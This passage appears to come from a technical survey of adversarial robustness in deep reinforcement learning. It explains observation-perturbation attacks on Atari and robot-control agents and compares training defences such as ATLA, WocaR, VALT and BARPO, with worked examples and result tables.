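SHIFT shows a different weakness from an attack at ε = 1/255. When the pedestrians have vanished from the image, driving on is the right response to what the agent sees, and a human driver watching the same screen would also drive on. To recover the missing information, the agent would need a second sensor or a memory of earlier frames that contradict the false one, and the invented sequence is designed to avoid such contradictions. The result is therefore mainly evidence about how much an agent should trust a single source of observations.

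### Limiting the lost reward

A fixed ε also does not account for how much a perturbation matters at a given moment. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare an open field with a narrow bridge. An agent in the field can lose almost all its information for a moment and still recover, but on the bridge the same attack may make the task impossible for any agent.

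They therefore limit the damage instead of only the size of the change. Let Q be the best achievable return from a state and action without attacks, and Q_worst the best achievable return under the strongest attack in the perturbation set. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if an agent adapted to it could still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst).

With Q = 10, Q_worst = 0 and α = 0.3, a return of at least 3 must remain possible. The attacker can use large perturbations in the field, where they reduce the achievable return only slightly, but must use small ones on the bridge. In practice, Schott and colleagues choose the direction and size of each perturbation separately, and a learned critic estimates the return that would remain at each size.

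The limit depends on what an adapted agent could achieve, so an attack within it may still ruin the performance of the agent actually under attack. The limit is therefore a poor measure of how much damage a real attacker could do. Schott and colleagues designed it for training, where an agent that fails completely whatever it does gets no useful signal.

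## Training agents to withstand perturbed observations, 2017 to 2026

Adversarial training had made image classifiers more robust, so researchers tried the same method on agents. In 2017 Behzadan and Munir perturbed some of the frames that DQN agents saw while learning, and stored these frames with the rest of the agents' experience. Zhang and colleagues report that this training raised the Pong score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5.

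When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment but attacked only half of the frames during training, the Pong agent scored 10.1 without an attack, instead of 21.0, and still scored −21 under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. PPO agents did even worse. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, an ordinary agent earned 3,168 without an attack. An agent attacked on half of its training steps earned 174, and one attacked on all of them earned 6.

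### Why perturbed experience harms learning

Unlike a classifier, an agent collects its own training data. If perturbations make a robot fall after a few steps, it collects little data about the rewards for walking well. Early in training, the agent's preferred action may also be a mistake, in which case the agent learns nothing useful from an attack that pushes it away from that action.

Perturbed observations can also corrupt the learning targets. A DQN adjusts its estimate for each step towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and the best next action is worth 10, so the correct target is 9.9. If a perturbation of the next observation lowers the network's estimate to 6, the target becomes 5.94. The step before that then gets a target of about 5.88, and the error spreads backwards through the episode.

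*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) uses two networks. A Q-network learns in the usual way, without adversarial examples. A student network, which plays the game, learns to choose the Q-network's preferred action even when PGD has perturbed the observation. That action serves as the label that reinforcement learning otherwise lacks, so the student can be trained as a classifier. Under four-step PGD at ε = 0.004 (about 1/255), the student scored 15.9 in Pong, compared with −20.7 for an ordinary DQN.

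Direct adversarial training does not always prevent an agent from learning. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained another Hopper agent against attacks based on its critic, and it earned a reward of 2,755 when not attacked. But its reward fell to 291 under the strongest of six attacks, less than half of the ordinary agent's 636. The critic attack used in training was too weak to prepare the agent for stronger attacks.

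### A bound on the lost reward

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues changed the training loss instead of the stored experience. Their starting point was a bound on how much reward an attacker can take away. It uses the total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If an attack changes an agent's action probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the distance is 0.1. The bound is

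max over s of [V(s) − V_adv(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(s), π(ŝ)),

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max.

Here V is the expected return without an attack, V_adv the return under the worst adversary, π(s) the agent's action distribution in state s, and R_max the largest absolute reward. If no perturbation changes the action distribution, the attacker cannot lower the expected return.

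In practice the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times R_max, so a total variation of only 0.01 allows a loss of about 198 times R_max. Returns lie between −100 and 100 times R_max, so the greatest possible loss is 200 times R_max, and the bound rules out nothing once the total variation exceeds about 0.0101.

Small changes in the action distribution can still greatly reduce an agent's expected return. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls, and an attack gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step. Its expected return drops from 100 to about 50, which is only a quarter of the loss the bound allows. The theorem gives a reason to keep the action distribution stable, but no useful guarantee for agents with long horizons.

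### Penalising changes in the action

Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues use the fact that it is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence used in TRADES. For a PPO agent with mean action μ(s) and fixed covariance matrix Σ, this leads to the penalty

½ · sum over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight κ, to the usual PPO loss. The MAD attack tries to increase the same expression that appears inside the maximum. Because these agents have trained against that objective, testing them with MAD overstates their robustness.

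For a DQN, the penalty concerns the preferred action a* in the true state:

sum over s of max{ max over ŝ in B(s) of [ max over a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c },

where c is a small positive constant. If some perturbation puts another action ahead by 0.2, the penalty for that state is 0.2. Once a* leads by at least c throughout the perturbation set, the penalty stays at −c and stops influencing the weights.

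Both penalties contain an inner maximisation, which Zhang and colleagues handle in two ways. The first is a gradient search, using PGD for DQN and the same noisy search as in MAD for PPO. As with classifiers, this search may underestimate the maximum. The second, convex relaxation, gives an upper bound, and lowering that bound also limits the true maximum. It replaces each ReLU unit with a simpler region that contains all its possible outputs. For example, if a unit's input lies between −1 and 3, the region reaches up to the straight line from an output of 0 at −1 to an output of 3 at 3. At an input of 0, the real output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.75.

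The table shows Atari scores under attack. The student network's scores come from Fischer and colleagues, who used four PGD steps. The other scores are for ten steps at ε = 1/255.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbed frames | −21.0 | 0.0 | 9 | 14 |
| Student network | 15.9 | 27.9 | 121 | 9,293 |
| Penalty, PGD | 21.0 | 23.7 | 1,006 | 20,402 |
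| Penalty, convex relaxation | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,232 | 44,732 |

The student network's disadvantage in BankHeist comes largely from weaker basic training, since the ordinary DQN scored 222 in that study and 1,308 in the other. With convex relaxation, 50 PGD steps did no more damage than ten. The relaxation also certified that no perturbation within the budget could change any of the agent's actions in Pong, which guarantees its score. In RoadRunner it certified only 47.5% of actions.

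On the Hopper robot (ε = 0.075), the penalty raised the lowest reward under five attacks from 734 to between 1,224 and 1,403, depending on the inner method. On Walker2d (ε = 0.05), the lowest reward rose from 914 to between 2,076 and 2,468. On Humanoid, whose observations contain 376 numbers, the penalty also raised the reward without an attack, from 5,271 with ordinary PPO to 6,624 with the gradient search.

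### Alternating with a learned adversary

A stable network does not fix a policy that depends on knowing its exact position, like the one on the small grid in the previous section. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent together with the learned adversary that they had introduced as an attack. The method, called ATLA, repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, let the agent act on perturbed observations, and update the agent with PPO.
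2. Hold the agent fixed, let the adversary practise against it with the reward reversed, and update the adversary with PPO.

When the adversary is fixed, the agent's task is one with unreliable observations, and earlier observations can help it work out the true state. On the grid, an approximate solver for such tasks found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. These solvers can't handle tasks as large as the robot tasks, so Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

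They trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward across six kinds of attack, including the learned adversary. The budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
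| Penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than the penalty on all four robots, although the paper's text describes it as better on Hopper and Walker2d. Memory alone did not help either: an ordinary LSTM agent fell to −886 on HalfCheetah. Combining the learned adversary, memory and the penalty did best on every robot, by the widest margin on HalfCheetah and Ant. This supports the idea that the penalty and the learned adversary correct different weaknesses.

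### RADIAL and WocaR

RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, also penalises an agent for harmful outputs that inputs in the perturbation set could produce, but uses interval arithmetic to bound them. For example, if two inputs lie within 0.1 of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, the weighted sum in a unit with weights 2 and −1 lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Passing such intervals through the whole network takes little computation but can overestimate how harmful the outputs could be. If two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0.5 and 1.1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6.

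WocaR, from Liang and colleagues in 2022, adds a critic that estimates the return under continued attack. For each next state, it uses convex relaxation to find the actions that a perturbation could cause, and chooses the one with the lowest estimated value. Training then mixes this critic's estimates with the ordinary ones. For the delivery robot in the previous section, the average of the values with and without further attacks is 9.5 for the wide road and 5.25 for the cliff path, so the robot learns to take the wide road. WocaR doesn't train a separate adversary, so it avoids the extra practice that ATLA requires.

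### Reusing stored experience

ATLA roughly doubles the number of training steps an agent needs. It also relies on PPO, an on-policy method that learns only from recent behaviour. Off-policy methods such as SAC need far fewer steps because they reuse old experience, but an adversary trained on that experience learns to attack an earlier version of the agent.

In June 2025, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues presented a method called VALT in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that avoids training the adversary separately. The adversary gains whatever reward the agent loses, so its value function is the agent's with the sign reversed. A single critic that accounts for later attacks can therefore serve both. VALT derives the adversary from this critic in one of two ways.

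The soft version makes each false observation s̃ more likely the lower its value V(s, s̃) is for the agent:

ν(s̃ given s) ∝ p(s̃ given s) · exp(−V(s, s̃)/α),

where p is uniform over the ℓ∞ ball and α sets how aggressive the adversary is. If the only two candidates have values of 10 and 8, the adversary chooses the more harmful one 88% of the time with α = 1 and 55% of the time with α = 10. The other version mixes the worst observation found by a PGD-like search with random ones.

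The table gives the lowest reward under eight attacks, at the same budgets as before. The VALT agents also used the 2020 penalty, except on Walker2d.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| VALT, soft | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |
| VALT, PGD-like search | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |

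VALT was clearly more robust on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper, ordinary SAC was already nearly as robust, and on Walker2d the penalty alone did slightly better. The agents needed 0.5 to 3 million training steps, compared with 10 to 20 million for ATLA.

For four of the eight VALT agents, the strongest attack was PGD on the agent's own critic, not a learned adversary. This fits the delivery robot example, where a step-by-step search is enough once the critic's values include the effect of later attacks.

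### Defences under stronger attacks

Li, Lv and colleagues compared several defences under the same six attacks in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025). They trained 17 agents per method and reported median results. The table shows the results for Walker2d at ε = 0.05.

| Training | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Director and actor |
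| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 4,662 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| Penalty | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| RADIAL | 2,531 | 2,316 | 1,239 | 426 | 1,353 |
| WocaR | 4,226 | 4,373 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |

Under the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, even the ordinary agent looked robust. The planned attacks removed at least about three quarters of each agent's reward, but no single attack was the strongest against all four agents.

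The next table compares the lowest rewards that different studies measured for the same training methods.

| Training | Tested by | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Penalty | Nakanishi and colleagues | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| Penalty | Li and colleagues | 1,286 | 997 | 1,443 | 2,355 |
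| RADIAL | Li and colleagues | 993 | 426 | 1,327 | 2,364 |
| WocaR | Nakanishi and colleagues | 1,575 | 3,791 | 1,566 | −637 |
| WocaR | Li and colleagues | 1,171 | 1,064 | 2,270 | 1,830 |

The studies rank the methods differently. On Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues found WocaR far more robust than the penalty, while Li and colleagues found almost no difference. Results vary a lot between training runs, and the studies used different network types, amounts of training and sets of attacks.

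An agent's measured robustness also depends on the algorithm that trains the adversary. The penalised Walker2d agent received a reward of 3,967 when Nakanishi and colleagues trained the director-and-actor attack with PPO, but only 281 when they trained the same kind of attack with SAC. An agent may therefore score well against a learned adversary only because the adversary was poorly trained.

Robustness inside the ℓ∞ ball may not extend to other changes either. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz tested game-playing agents with more natural changes to the screen, such as altered brightness, blur and small rotations. The attacker didn't need the agent's gradients to find harmful changes of this kind. Like ℓ∞-trained classifiers, agents from leading adversarial training methods were vulnerable to other kinds of change, but these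 agents were also more vulnerable than ordinary ones.

Some defences filter the agent's observations without changing the agent. Mohan and colleagues compared seven such filters and found that averaging the last three observations worked consistently well, while some others did more harm than the attacks. However, their attacks use the policy's gradients without accounting for the filter. An attacker who knew about the averaging could keep the perturbation steady from step to step, so that averaging would not remove it.

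### The tension between reward and robustness

Training against the strongest available adversary can greatly reduce an agent's reward when it is not under attack. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that maximises only the reward under such an adversary. The table also includes their remedy, BARPO. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, followed by the lowest reward under six attacks.

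| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Ant trained against the strongest adversary lost almost nothing under attack, but earned only a third of the ordinary agent's reward to begin with.

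Li and colleagues argue that the two goals need not conflict in principle. If no allowed perturbation changes which action is best, one policy can be optimal both with and without attacks. This condition excludes the three-state example in the previous section, where the adversary could make the agent confuse states that required different actions. However, the robot experiments use ordinary ℓ∞ balls, which are not guaranteed to meet the condition.

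On this account, the problem is that training gets stuck. In a made-up example with four policies, training starts at policy A and moves to a neighbouring policy only if that policy has a higher return.

| Return | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Strongest adversary | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Milder adversary | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 6 |

Ordinary training ends at D, which earns 10 without an attack but only 2 under the strongest one. Training against the strongest adversary never leaves A, because B does poorly under attack. With the milder adversary, training passes through B and stops at C, the best policy under the strongest attack. In a real two-state problem that Li and colleagues analysed, about a third of starting policies ended at a poor solution like A.

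BARPO therefore trains against a milder adversary, which maximises the change in the agent's action distribution rather than the loss of reward. The 2020 method uses the same MAD objective but only penalises the change, whereas BARPO trains the agent on the rewards it earns under attack. BARPO also adds the unattacked objective to the training loss.

An ablation separates the two changes. Adding the ordinary objective to training with the strongest adversary was enough to restore most of the normal reward, but the lowest reward under attack was still only 1,130 on Hopper and 1,185 on Ant. Replacing the adversary with the milder one raised these figures to 1,340 and 2,825. The choice of adversary therefore matters for robustness, as the explanation predicts. But the milder adversary may also help simply because it is easier to compute accurately, and the robot experiments don't distinguish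 between these possibilities. BARPO's Hopper agent still lost 64% of its reward under the strongest attack.
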